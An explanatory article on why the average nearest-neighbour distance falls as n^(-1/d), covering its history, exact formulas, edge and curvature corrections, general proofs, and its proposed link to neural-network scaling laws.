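# How nearest-neighbour distance shrinks with sample size: the n^(-1/d) rate as a model of learning from data

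## What is nearest-neighbour distance, and why might it limit learning?

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new point to the closest point in a data set. If the set holds n random points and the new point comes from the same source, this distance shrinks on average roughly in proportion to n^(-1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. On a line, ten times as much data cuts the distance by about 90%, while in ten dimensions it cuts it by only about 20%. The rate matters because many prediction methods work by finding past cases that resemble a new one. Since 2020, researchers have also used it to explain why neural networks improve slowly and regularly as their training data grow.

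### Predicting by copying the closest example

Suppose a 100 km road has a few thermometers along it, and someone wants the temperature at a spot between them. The simplest method is to copy the reading of the closest thermometer. In their textbook *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, Biau and Devroye (2015) describe the general idea as "rummaging through old data for the closest match".

How wrong the copied answer can be depends on how sharply the temperature changes along the road. Say it never changes by more than 0.2 °C per kilometre. A thermometer 3 km away then gives an answer that is off by at most 0.6 °C, and one 30 km away could be off by 6 °C. Mathematicians call a function with such a cap on its rate of change a Lipschitz function. Formally, there is a constant K such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y| for every pair of points x and y; on the road K is 0.2 °C per kilometre.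 For the copying rule this gives

error at x ≤ K × (distance from x to the nearest training point).

Of the terms on the right-hand side, more data can change only the distance. Extra thermometers therefore improve the guarantee only if one of them is closer to the spot in question than the nearest existing one.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error. If the temperature is the same everywhere on the road, the copied answer is correct at any distance. The inequality also assumes that the thermometers are exact. If a reading is noisy, the copied answer includes that noise, however close the thermometer is.

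### The setting, and how to read an exponent

The general version replaces the road with a space of d dimensions. The n training points and a new test point are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Each point is a list of d coordinates, and the Euclidean distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The distance from a point x to a set S is the smallest distance from x to any member of S. *Nearest-Neighbor Searching and Metric Space Dimensions* (Clarkson, 2005) uses the same definition for spaces with other measures of distance.

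Dimension here means the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For points that fill a cube, this equals the number of coordinates. For photographs or text, it may be far smaller, because most combinations of pixel values or words never occur.

A nearest-neighbour distance depends on which points happen to be drawn, so the theory uses its expected value, the average over all possible draws of the training set and the test point. Even when this average is small, a few test points can lie far from every training point, in regions where data are rare.

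A quantity y follows a power law in n if y = C × n^(-α) for some constants C and α. Multiplying n by any factor k then multiplies y by k^(-α), whatever the starting value of n. We call α the exponent, ignoring the minus sign. Taking logarithms gives log y = log C − α log n, so a power law plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope −α. Two points on the line are enough to find α. If the average distance is 0.20 with 100 training points and 0.10 with 800, the distance has halved while n has grown eightfold, so α is log 2 / log 8 = 1/3, which is the exponent for three dimensions. Unlike these distances, prediction error may level off above zero as n grows, in which case the plot is curved unless the remaining error is subtracted first.

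### Why each dimension costs so much

A regular grid shows why the spacing between points depends on the dimension d. A line of length 1 needs about 1/s points at spacing s, a square of side 1 needs about (1/s)^2, and a unit cube in d dimensions needs about (1/s)^d. Halving the spacing therefore multiplies the number of points by 2^d. *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (Liu, 2023) gets the same relationship by cutting a unit cube into n equal smaller cubes, each with side n^(-1/d).

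| Dimension d | Points for spacing 0.1 | Points for spacing 0.05 | Cost of halving the spacing | Spacing after a thousandfold increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 times the points | 1/1,000 of the original |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 4 times | about 1/32 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times | 1/10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion | 1,024 times | about 1/2 |

The last row is the relevant one for learning. In ten dimensions, a thousandfold increase in data brings the points only about twice as close together. This halves the copying rule's worst-case error, and halving it again requires another thousandfold increase.

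Random points clump in some places and leave gaps in others instead of forming a grid, so the count above is an intuition, not a proof. Switching from a grid to random draws changes the constant in front but not the exponent, because the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius in either case.

### Where the idea comes from

Most people call this problem the "curse of dimensionality". The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term while working on dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions by working backwards from the end. The method requires a calculation for every combination of the variables' values. Ten variables with 100 possible values each have 10^20 combinations, far too many for the computers of Bellman's time to go through.

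The nearest-neighbour rule has a separate origin in statistics. Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, asked how to decide which of two populations an observation came from when nothing is known about the shape of either distribution. They proposed taking the k sample points closest to the observation and comparing how many came from each population. They proved that, as the samples grow without bound, the decisions agree in the limit with those of the best rule for someone who knows both distributions, provided that k also grows but becomes a vanishing share of the samples. For samples of moderate size, they reported only that experiments were under way.

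Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that if the best possible classifier errs with probability p, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies a single neighbour, errs with probability at most 2p(1 − p) given unlimited data. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, for example, the rule is wrong at most 18% of the time. Cover showed in 1968 that in one dimension the rule's excess error over its unlimited-data value falls as 1/n^2, so ten times the data removes 99% of the excess.

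Higher dimensions are less encouraging. About two decades later, Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh proved in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier* that for smooth distributions in d dimensions the excess error falls as n^(-2/d), the square of the rate for the distance. In 20 dimensions, halving the excess requires about a thousand times as much data. The proof assumes that the density stays above some positive level wherever data can occur, which rules out the bell curve. So they simulated two bell-shaped classes in one to five dimensions, with up to 200 training points and at least 160,000 trials for each estimate. The error rates followed the predicted power law here too, although the three researchers chose the height of each fitted line by eye.

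Snapp and his co-authors were already thinking about neural networks, predictors with many adjustable weights that training fits to examples. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so they suggested that networks also rely on closeness and might need samples that grow exponentially with the dimension. They knew of a contrary result from 1989, in which Eric Baum and David Haussler showed that a sample proportional to a network's capacity is enough in principle to find nearly the best weights for that network. This capacity typically grows only polynomially with the dimension. But Snapp's group argued that the best weights for a badly chosen network may still predict poorly. Someone who doesn't know in advance which network suits the problem has to search among all of them, and the group expected that search to resemble the nearest-neighbour case.

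Interest in the subject revived after 2017, because by then there were measurements to explain. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they used subsets of the same data set, roughly doubling the size each time. In all four areas the error fell as a power of n once the training set was large enough for the network to do better than guessing. Other researchers had reported such curves for single applications, and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several from 2015 to 2018, but the Baidu experiments covered four.

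Most existing theory predicted exponents of 1/2 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues mostly found values between 0.07 and 0.35. For models that predict the next word, two quite different network designs both gave about 0.066. With an exponent that small, doubling the data lowers the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) by 4 to 5%, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times the data if the trend held that far. Better designs lowered the loss at every data size without changing the exponent, which suggested that the exponent depended more on the data than on the network.

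A rate of n^(-1/d) has both features, since its exponent is below 1/2 when d exceeds 2 and the rate depends only on the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) used the 2^d count to explain how loss falls as a network gains parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the number of training points, where the quantity that shrinks is the nearest-neighbour distance.

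### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often confuse three claims about the n^(-1/d) rate because all three contain the same expression. One is a theorem about distances, one is a theorem about errors, and one is a conjecture about neural networks. The grounds for believing them are quite different.

If we draw n training points and a test point from a distribution in d dimensions that meets some fairly mild conditions, the expected nearest-neighbour distance is of order n^(-1/d). This theorem concerns only the points, not temperatures, labels or learning, so it holds however the data are used.

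The error theorem adds a target function and a predictor. Bahri and colleagues assume that both are Lipschitz and that the predictor matches the target exactly at every training point. They prove that the average loss is then at most a constant times n^(-1/d), provided the loss is also Lipschitz and is zero wherever the prediction is correct. This upper bound doesn't rule out a method that does better. Showing that no method can do better across a whole class of functions requires a separate proof.

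The exponent in the error theorem also depends on how error is measured. If the copied answer is wrong by an amount proportional to the distance, the average absolute error falls as n^(-1/d) and the average squared error as n^(-2/d). Rohin Shah, summarising the work of Bahri and colleagues for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that the loss near a training point must grow with the square of the distance, because a perfectly fitted model has minimised its loss there. Shah withdrew the argument after a reader objected that fitting the value at a point does not fit the slope around it. The squared rate is right for squared error, but only because the error is squared.

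The neural-network conjecture is that the loss of real networks on real data falls as a power of n, and that the dimension of the data sets the exponent, because more examples let a network divide the data's space more finely. Its proponents present it as a conjecture. Sharma and Kaplan use the word "conjectural" in the heading of the section that applies their argument to networks. Bahri and colleagues prove their upper limit and say they expect it to serve as an estimate of typical behaviour too.

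The conjecture could fail in at least two ways even if both theorems are true. First, the constant in the error theorem contains the predictor's Lipschitz constant, which the theorem allows to change as a network trains on more data. Second, the target may have a structure that a learner can exploit. If the temperature falls at a steady rate along the road, two exact readings determine the line, and someone who fits a line can predict the temperature everywhere without error, however far away the nearest thermometer is.

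Measured power laws do not settle the question either, since other mechanisms also produce straight lines on a log-log plot. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) studies the conjecture with a deliberately simple learner, a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a number by starting from the value at the closest training point. That learner's error depends on distance by construction, but whether a neural network's does has to be tested, by measuring the dimension of the data and the exponent of the loss separately and checking whether the exponent matches the value predicted from the dimension.

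## Why is the exponent 1/d?

The exponent is 1/d because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points fall evenly over a region without edges, a short calculation gives an exact formula for the average nearest-neighbour distance. *Intrinsic dimension of quantum sampling data from nearest-neighbor Hamming distances* (2026) traces the problem to Paul Hertz, who in 1909 derived how far apart neighbouring molecules lie in an ideal gas. Astronomers later needed the same calculation for neighbouring stars.

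### The chance that every training point misses

Suppose n training points are scattered uniformly over a region of volume 1. Suppose also that the region wraps around so that it has no edges, like a square whose left side joins its right and whose top joins its bottom.

Let V_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. It equals 2 in one dimension (the segment from −1 to 1), π in two and 4π/3 in three. The general formula is V_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(1 + d/2), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m. A ball of radius r has volume V_d r^d.

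Draw such a ball around the test point. Each training point lands inside it with probability V_d r^d and misses it with probability 1 − V_d r^d. The nearest-neighbour distance R exceeds r exactly when all n points miss, and the points are independent, so

P(R > r) = (1 − V_d r^d)^n.

The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under this curve:

E[R] = ∫ (1 − V_d r^d)^n dr,

where r runs from 0 to the radius at which the ball has volume 1. Now substitute u = V_d r^d, so that r = V_d^(-1/d) u^(1/d). The integral becomes

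E[R] = V_d^(-1/d) × (1/d) ∫ u^(1/d − 1) (1 − u)^n du, with u from 0 to 1.

Mathematicians know this last integral as the Beta function B(1/d, n + 1), which equals Γ(1/d) Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/d). Since (1/d) Γ(1/d) = Γ(1 + 1/d), the result is

E[R] = V_d^(-1/d) × Γ(1 + 1/d) × Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/d).

For large n the final ratio approaches n^(-1/d), which leaves

E[R] ≈ V_d^(-1/d) × Γ(1 + 1/d) × n^(-1/d).

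Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, derive the exact formula in two ways. Their N counts the point they measure from, so it equals n + 1 here.

In one dimension, V_1 = 2, Γ(2) = 1 and the ratio of gamma functions is 1/(n + 1), so E[R] = 1/(2(n + 1)). A direct argument gives the same result. On a circle of circumference 1, the n training points and the test point cut the circle into n + 1 arcs with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The distance to the nearest neighbour is the length of the shorter of the two arcs next to the test point, which averages half that, or 1/(2(n + 1)).

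### What each factor does

V_d^(-1/d) is the radius of a ball with volume 1. Multiplying it by n^(-1/d) gives the radius of a ball with volume 1/n, which contains one training point on average.

The factor Γ(1 + 1/d) corrects for the difference between the average radius and the radius of a ball of average volume. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti show that the ball reaching out to the nearest neighbour has an average volume of 1/(n + 1) in every dimension. The radius of a ball with that volume overestimates the average distance whenever d is 2 or more. The correction is mild, since Γ(1 + 1/d) is 0.886 for d = 2 and 0.951 for d = 10, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

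So neither factor affects the exponent, which comes only from the step that converts a volume to a radius. If the data lay on a three-dimensional sheet inside a ten-dimensional space, the share of points within distance r would grow as r^3, and the same steps would give n^(-1/3).

The dimension also affects the distance through V_d, the volume of the unit ball. This volume peaks at five dimensions and then falls towards zero, so the radius of a ball with volume 1 keeps growing, roughly as the square root of d/17 for large d.

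For d = 10, V_10 = π^5/120 ≈ 2.55, so V_10^(-1/10) ≈ 0.911. The constant is this value times Γ(1.1) ≈ 0.951, or about 0.866. With 1,000 training points, n^(-1/10) is about 0.501 and the average nearest-neighbour distance is about 0.43. With 1,000,000 points the distance is about 0.22, more than a fifth of the side of a unit cube. The table compares these distances with those in lower dimensions.

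| d | Constant in front of n^(-1/d) | Average distance, n = 1,000 | Average distance, n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.17 | 0.042 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 1,024 times |

For d = 20, halving the distance takes slightly more than a million times as much data.

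Placing the training points carefully, instead of drawing them at random, improves only the constant. Balls of radius r around any n points cover a volume of at most n V_d r^d, so at most that share of test points can lie within r of a training point. Integrating as before shows that the average distance is at least d/(d + 1) × V_d^(-1/d) n^(-1/d). On a line, evenly spaced points reach this bound, which is half the average for random points. In ten dimensions, no arrangement can reduce the average distance by more than 5% compared with random points. *Representation Gap* (2026) compares the best placement with random draws for squared distance, and both give n^(-2/d).

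### Spread, further neighbours and powers of the distance

The formula for P(R > r) contains the whole distribution of R as well as its average. Setting V_d r^d = t/n gives

P(n V_d R^d > t) = (1 − t/n)^n,

which tends to e^(-t) as n grows. In other words, n V_d R^d tends to an exponential random variable with mean 1, whatever the dimension. The distance itself then follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model for the smallest of many random values. Granzotti and Martinez (2015), in *Distance statistics in random media*, derive the same distribution for points scattered at a constant average density through unlimited space, and their simulations in two dimensions match it up to the fifth neighbour.

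Taking the d-th root of an exponential variable reduces its spread relative to its average. The standard deviation of R is 100% of the average in one dimension, 52% in two and 12% in ten. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, about 90% of test points have a nearest neighbour between 0.34 and 0.51 away, even though balls with those two radii differ in volume by a factor of almost 60. In high dimension, then, most test points are about the average distance from their nearest example, and much closer matches are rare.

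Many methods average several neighbours to reduce noise, so the distance to the k-th nearest point matters too. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti obtain it by requiring k − 1 points inside the ball, one in a thin shell at its surface and the rest outside. In the notation used here,

E[R_k] = V_d^(-1/d) × Γ(k + 1/d)/Γ(k) × Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + 1 + 1/d).

Only the middle factor depends on k, so all neighbours approach at the same rate. The second neighbour is on average 1 + 1/d times as far away as the first. That is twice as far on a line but only 10% farther in ten dimensions, where the tenth neighbour is about 32% farther away than the first. In high dimension, a method that uses ten neighbours instead of one therefore relies on points that are not much farther away.

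Prediction error often depends on a power of the distance, such as its square. The same integral with r^p in place of r gives

E[R^p] ≈ V_d^(-p/d) × Γ(1 + p/d) × n^(-p/d).

The average squared distance thus falls as n^(-2/d). The power p = d gives 1/n, which is the statement about average volume again.

### When the data are denser in some places than others

Real data cluster, so suppose they have a density f. A new point then falls in a small region of volume v around x with probability about f(x) v. The calculation now has two steps, and the dimension appears only in the second.

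The first step is to find the probability that a new draw falls closer to the test point than the nearest training point does. Each training point defines a ball centred on the test point, with the training point on its boundary. Györfi, Henze and Walk (2018), in *The limit distribution of the maximum probability nearest neighbor ball*, use the fact that the probability of a new draw falling inside this ball is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The nearest neighbour's ball has the smallest of these n probabilities, which exceeds p with probability (1 − p)^n. This holds for every density in every dimension.

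The second step converts probability into distance. If f barely changes within a small ball around x, the probability inside is about f(x) V_d r^d. Given the test point, n R^d therefore tends to an exponential variable with rate f(x) V_d, a limit that *On a rank-based Azadkia-Chatterjee correlation coefficient* (2024) uses in studying a measure of dependence between variables. The average distance from a test point at x is about

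V_d^(-1/d) Γ(1 + 1/d) × (n f(x))^(-1/d).

Test points come from the same density, so the overall average weights this by f(x):

E[R] ≈ V_d^(-1/d) Γ(1 + 1/d) × n^(-1/d) × ∫ f(x)^(1 − 1/d) dx.

Uneven data change the integral but not the exponent. The integral equals 1 for uniform data on a region of volume 1 and is smaller for any other density on that region. Clustering therefore brings examples closer on average, but it helps less in high dimensions. Suppose that 90% of the data fall evenly in 1% of the volume and the rest fall evenly elsewhere. The integral is then about 0.41 in two dimensions and 0.70 in ten. In ten dimensions, uniform data would need about 36 times as many examples to achieve the same 30% reduction in distance. Even with clustering, each further halving of the distance requires the same multiple of data as it does for uniform data.

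Wade (2007), in *Explicit laws of large numbers for random nearest-neighbour type graphs*, gives these constants and notes that they also hold for other ways of measuring distance if V_d is the volume of the corresponding unit ball. For example, if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the unit ball is a cube of side 2, so V_d = 2^d, and the exponent is still 1/d.

The argument so far is informal, because it treats f as constant near each point and then averages over all points, including those in very sparse regions. Penrose and Yukich (2009), in *Laws of large numbers and nearest neighbor distances*, establish two sets of conditions under which it is correct:

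- The data occupy a finite union of bounded convex sets with non-empty interiors, and on these sets f stays between two positive constants. The corresponding formula then holds for every positive power of the distance.
- The data may extend to infinity, but the integral of f^(1 − 1/d) must be finite, and so must the average of |X|^r for some r greater than d/(d − 1). This version covers the average distance when d is at least 2.

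The second condition on r limits the effect of outliers. If the average of |X|^r is finite only up to some r, the farthest of n points typically lies at a distance of order n^(1/r). A test point has a chance of about 1/n of being that far out, so such points contribute about n^(1/r − 1) to the average nearest-neighbour distance. This is smaller than n^(-1/d) only if r exceeds d/(d − 1). Penrose and Yukich showed that there are bounded, continuous densities with a finite integral for which n^(1/d) E[R] is unbounded, which disproved an earlier claim that a finite integral was enough.

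The bell curve meets the second set of conditions in two or more dimensions. With variance 1 in every direction, the integral of f^(1 − 1/d) is about 4.2 for d = 10. In one dimension, f^(1 − 1/d) equals 1 wherever data can occur, so the integral is the length of that range, which is infinite for a bell curve.

When the distance is raised to a power p greater than d, the corresponding integral contains a negative power of the density f and is infinite for bell-shaped data. Liitiäinen (2011), in *Asymptotic Moments of Near Neighbor Distances for the Gaussian Distribution*, finds that the averages of these powers behave very differently from those for bounded data. Distributions without a density need a separate proof.

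### Curved spaces

Data may lie on a curved surface, where the volume of a ball is no longer exactly V_d r^d. Percus and Martin (1998), in *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds*, calculated how curvature affects the average distance. A closed manifold is a finite space without edges that looks flat at close range, such as the surface of a sphere or a doughnut.

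If the manifold is flat everywhere, like the wrapped square, the formula for R_k is accurate except for an error that shrinks exponentially in n. Expanding the gamma functions gives

E[R_k] = V_d^(-1/d) × Γ(k + 1/d)/Γ(k) × n^(-1/d) × [1 − (1/d + 1/d^2)/(2n) + ...].

The bracket is close to 1 even for modest samples, differing from it by less than 0.01% for d = 10 and n = 1,000. In high dimensions, the exponentially small error can be larger than this difference, because the formula fails once a ball wraps around and overlaps itself. In a wrapped ten-dimensional cube with 1,000 training points, about 8% of test points have a nearest neighbour beyond the radius at which this overlap begins.

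The exponent is the same on a curved surface, since any smooth surface looks flat within a small enough ball. Curvature changes only the later terms. A disc on a sphere has slightly less area than a flat disc of the same radius, so neighbours are slightly farther away. For a two-dimensional surface of area 1, Percus and Martin average the distance over the whole surface and find that the relative correction of order 1/n depends only on k and the number of holes. It is therefore the same for a sphere that has been stretched or dented, but different for a doughnut. In higher dimensions the first curvature correction is of relative order n^(-2/d), so it shrinks more slowly, and its average over the surface depends on the shape. Percus and Martin checked the form of this correction in three dimensions and conjectured it for higher dimensions.

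### Edges

Most real data sets have edges. For example, a pixel cannot be darker than black. Near an edge, part of the ball sticks out into empty space, so the ball has to be larger before it reaches a training point.

An edge affects only test points within about one nearest-neighbour distance of it, a layer whose thickness is of order n^(-1/d). This layer contains a fraction of order n^(-1/d) of the test points, and the edge increases their nearest-neighbour distances, which are also of order n^(-1/d), by some constant factor. The edge therefore adds a term of order n^(-1/d) × n^(-1/d) = n^(-2/d) to the average distance.

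Liitiäinen, Corona and Lendasse (2008), in *A Boundary Corrected Expansion of the Moments of Nearest Neighbor Distributions*, prove this for regions with smooth or flat-sided boundaries and calculate the term exactly. It is proportional to an integral of f^(1 − 2/d) over the boundary, which for uniform data is proportional to the surface area. For the unit cube in three dimensions their formula comes to

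E[R] ≈ 0.554 n^(-1/3) + 0.182 n^(-2/3).

The edges thus add about 7% to the average distance at n = 100 and 3% at n = 1,000. In simulations with 100 to 5,000 points in a ball and in a cube, the corrected formula was an order of magnitude more accurate than the leading term. In his thesis, *Advances in the Theory of Nearest Neighbor Distributions* (2010), Liitiäinen shows that for smooth densities bounded away from zero on a bounded region, the edges cause more of the leading term's error than the unevenness of the data.

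The correction affects exponents estimated from measured distances. Because the second term shrinks faster than the first, a log-log plot is slightly too steep. A line through the cube's values at n = 100 and n = 10,000 gives an exponent of 0.345 instead of 0.333, which would suggest 2.9 dimensions instead of 3. In ten dimensions, n^(-1/d) is still 0.25 at a million points, so the edge term fades far more slowly, and the leading formula can be inaccurate for samples that are small for their dimension.

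## How is the rate proved for general distributions?

The formulas of the previous section assume a density that barely changes within a small ball. Many distributions have no such density. Some repeat exact values, some put all their probability on a curve with no volume, and some have a density that falls to zero at one end of the range. The exact constant may then be unknown, but inequalities still establish the exponent. The three standard proofs of the upper bound use, respectively, the probability inside each ball, the number of cells needed to cover the data, and the volume of balls packed around the points.

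As before, R is the distance from the test point to the nearest of n training points. The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every ball has positive probability, however small the ball. Its diameter D is the largest distance between any two of its points, so R never exceeds D. For any power p greater than 0,

E[R^p] = ∫ p r^(p − 1) P(R > r) dr, with r from 0 to D.

An upper bound on P(R > r) at every radius therefore gives an upper bound on the average of R^p.

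### When every ball contains enough probability

Suppose there is a constant c such that, for every x in the support and every r up to D, the ball of radius r around x has probability at least c r^d. For a test point at x, the nearest-neighbour distance exceeds r only if all n training points miss this ball, so

P(R > r) ≤ (1 − c r^d)^n ≤ exp(−n c r^d).

The second step uses the inequality 1 − u ≤ e^(−u). Integrating over r, with the substitution t = n c r^d, gives

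E[R] ≤ Γ(1 + 1/d) × (n c)^(-1/d).

The same steps applied to R^p give E[R^p] ≤ Γ(1 + p/d) (n c)^(-p/d). The argument fixes x, so the bound holds at every test point in the support and also on average over them. If the condition holds only up to a smaller radius r₀, the bound on E[R] gains a term of at most D exp(−n c r₀^d), which quickly becomes negligible as n grows.

For uniform data on the wrapped cube, c equals V_d and the bound matches the leading term of the exact formula. In an ordinary unit cube, a small ball centred on a corner has 1/2^d of its volume inside the cube, so c drops to V_d/2^d and the bound doubles.

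The condition does not require a density, and d need not be a whole number. *The Covering Radius of Randomly Distributed Points on a Manifold* (Reznikov and Saff, 2015) includes the Cantor set as an example. This set is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Choosing the left or right piece with equal probability at every stage gives a random point in the set. A piece of length 3^(-k) then has probability 2^(-k), so the probability within distance r of a point in the set grows as r^d, where d = log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The average nearest-neighbour distance therefore falls as about n^(-1.58), and ten times the data makes it about 38 times smaller.

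A single sparse spot violates the condition, even if the rate still holds. For example, suppose the density is 2x on the interval from 0 to 1. The probability within r of 0 is r^2, which is smaller than c r for small r, whatever c is. Yet the average distance is still about 1/(2n), as it is for uniform data, because very few test points fall near 0.

### When a few cells cover the support

The covering proof needs no condition on individual balls. It splits the support into N(r) cells, each of diameter at most r. One way to do this is to cover the support with balls of radius r/2 and assign each point to the first ball that contains it, so N(r) need not exceed the covering number for radius r/2. Let p_i be the probability of cell i.

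If the test point's cell contains a training point, that training point is at most r away. So R can exceed r only if the test point lands in a cell that all n training points missed, which gives

P(R > r) ≤ Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

A very likely cell contributes little to this sum because it almost certainly contains a training point, and a very unlikely cell contributes little because the test point rarely lands there. The function p(1 − p)^n is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is less than 1/(e n). Therefore

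P(R > r) ≤ N(r)/(e n),

however the distribution divides its probability among the cells.

Now suppose that N(r) ≤ C r^(-d) for every r up to D. For the unit cube, cutting each side into equal pieces shows that C = (2√d)^d is enough. The bound on P(R > r) equals 1 at the radius r* = (C/(e n))^(1/d). Below r*, use the fact that a probability is at most 1. Above r*, use the bound. The integral becomes

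E[R^p] ≤ r*^p + (C/(e n)) ∫ p r^(p − 1 − d) dr, with r from r* to D.

If p is less than d, small radii dominate the integral, and the result is

E[R^p] ≤ d/(d − p) × (C/(e n))^(p/d).

With p = 1, this proves the n^(-1/d) rate for the average distance in two or more dimensions. If p equals d, the integrand is proportional to 1/r, so every doubling of the radius contributes equally, and the bound is of order (log n)/n instead of 1/n. If p is greater than d, the largest radii contribute most of the integral, and the bound is of order 1/n.

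The approach goes back to Kulkarni and Posner's *Rates of convergence of nearest neighbor estimation under arbitrary sampling* (1995). They work in general metric spaces, where distance is defined but volume may not be, and express the convergence rate in terms of covering numbers. For bounded sets in d dimensions, they obtain a rate of n^(-2/d) for the prediction risk, with the same exponent as the squared distance.

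Their main result drops the assumption of random sampling. The points may come from any process, and the result concerns the distance from each new point to the nearest earlier one, averaged over time. The rate still holds, by a counting argument. Consider those of the first n points that were more than r away from every earlier point. Any two of these are more than r apart, so no cell contains two of them. There are therefore at most N(r) such points, even if someone deliberately chose the sequence to produce large distances. Their share of the first n points is at most N(r)/n, which is the bound above without the factor e.

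Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2010), in *On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate*, extend the random-sampling result to the k-th neighbour. Their proof relies on the average of 1/(probability of the ball of radius r around the test point), which is at most the covering number for radius r/2. Sparse regions make this reciprocal large, but test points land there rarely enough to compensate. For the squared distance to the nearest neighbour, with the support inside a ball of radius ρ, their bounds are

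- 16ρ²/n in one dimension,
- 8ρ²(1 + log n)/n in two dimensions,
- 8ρ² × d/(d − 2) × n^(-2/d) in three or more.

These are the cases p > d, p = d and p < d of the integral above, with p = 2. For the k-th neighbour, n/k replaces n and is rounded down to a whole number when p < d.

### When the data fit inside a bounded volume

The logarithm at p = d is an artifact of the covering proof, which bounds P(R > r) separately at each radius r. The worst distribution is different at each radius, and its cells at that scale have probabilities of about 1/n. Adding up the bounds treats a single distribution as if it could be the worst at every scale. The packing proof avoids this by bounding all the distances together.

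The test point and the n training points are n + 1 draws from the same distribution. Any of them is equally likely to be the test point, so E[R] is the expected average of R_1, ..., R_(n+1), where R_i is the distance from point i to the nearest of the other n. The remaining steps use only geometry and hold for any n + 1 points in the unit cube.

Let each point i be the centre of a ball of radius R_i/2, not including its surface. No two of these balls overlap. If balls i and j shared a point, their centres would be less than R_i/2 + R_j/2 apart, and so less than the larger of R_i and R_j. But the centres are at least that far apart, because R_i and R_j are the distances from points i and j to their nearest neighbours.

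The unit cube has diameter √d, so every point is within √d/2 of the centre and every ball has a radius of at most √d/2. All the balls therefore fit inside one ball of radius √d around the centre of the cube. Since they do not overlap, their total volume is at most the volume of that ball:

Σ V_d (R_i/2)^d ≤ V_d (√d)^d.

Dividing by V_d and by n + 1 shows that the average of R_i^d is at most (2√d)^d/(n + 1). Jensen's inequality, which for positive numbers implies that the d-th power of an average is at most the average of the d-th powers, then gives

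E[R] ≤ 2√d × (n + 1)^(-1/d).

The same argument gives (2√d)^p (n + 1)^(-p/d) for every power p up to and including d, with no logarithm.

This choice of enclosing ball comes from Liitiäinen's thesis. The closest earlier work he found was in materials physics, where researchers had derived such bounds in three dimensions. He also extends the bound to the k-th neighbour by showing that no location lies in more than k of the corresponding half-distance balls. The total volume of the balls is then at most k times the volume of the region that contains them, so the bound on the distance grows by a factor of k^(1/d). Biau and Devroye prove the bound for the squared distance with an enclosing cube instead of a ball.

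For powers greater than d, Jensen's inequality no longer helps, and Biau and Devroye show that the rate n^(-p/d) can fail. In an example on the line, the point 0 has probability 1/n and the point 1 has the rest. The test point is at 0 while all n training points are at 1 with probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^n, or about 1/(e n). The squared distance is then 1, so its average is at least about 1/(e n), whereas for uniform data it is of order 1/n^2. Because the distribution in this example changes with n, the example limits what a single bound for all distributions can achieve, but not the rate for any fixed distribution.

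The table compares the three proofs. The last column applies each to uniform data in a three-dimensional unit cube with n = 1,000, where the actual average distance is about 0.057.

| Proof | Assumption | Powers with rate n^(-p/d) | Bound on the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball mass | Every ball of radius r in the support has probability at least c r^d | All | 0.11 |
| Covering | At most C r^(-d) cells of diameter r cover the support | p < d | 0.37 |
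| Packing | The data lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space | p ≤ d | 0.35 |

The covering and packing figures are larger because they hold for every distribution on the cube, and they are crude in high dimension. The packing bound falls below √d, the largest distance possible in the cube, only when n + 1 exceeds 2^d, which in ten dimensions requires at least 1,024 training points. Liitiäinen improves the packing bound by treating the few very large distances separately. In two or more dimensions, the leading term then becomes 2 V_d^(-1/d) n^(-1/d), which is between 2 and 2.3 times the true value for uniform data.

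Packing gives a loose bound when the data occupy only a thin part of the space. Liitiäinen compares points spread over a square with points on its diagonal. The area argument gives n^(-1/2) for both because it does not account for the empty space around the diagonal. Counting how many points can be at least r apart gives a bound of order (log n)/n for the diagonal, much closer to the true rate of 1/n.

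### From bounds to limits

The volume bound also extends the limit formula of the previous section to densities that come arbitrarily close to zero, which the first of Penrose and Yukich's two sets of conditions excludes. Biau and Devroye show that, for the squared distance in three or more dimensions, any density on the unit cube will do:

n^(2/d) E[R^2] → V_d^(-2/d) Γ(1 + 2/d) ∫ f(x)^(1 − 2/d) dx.

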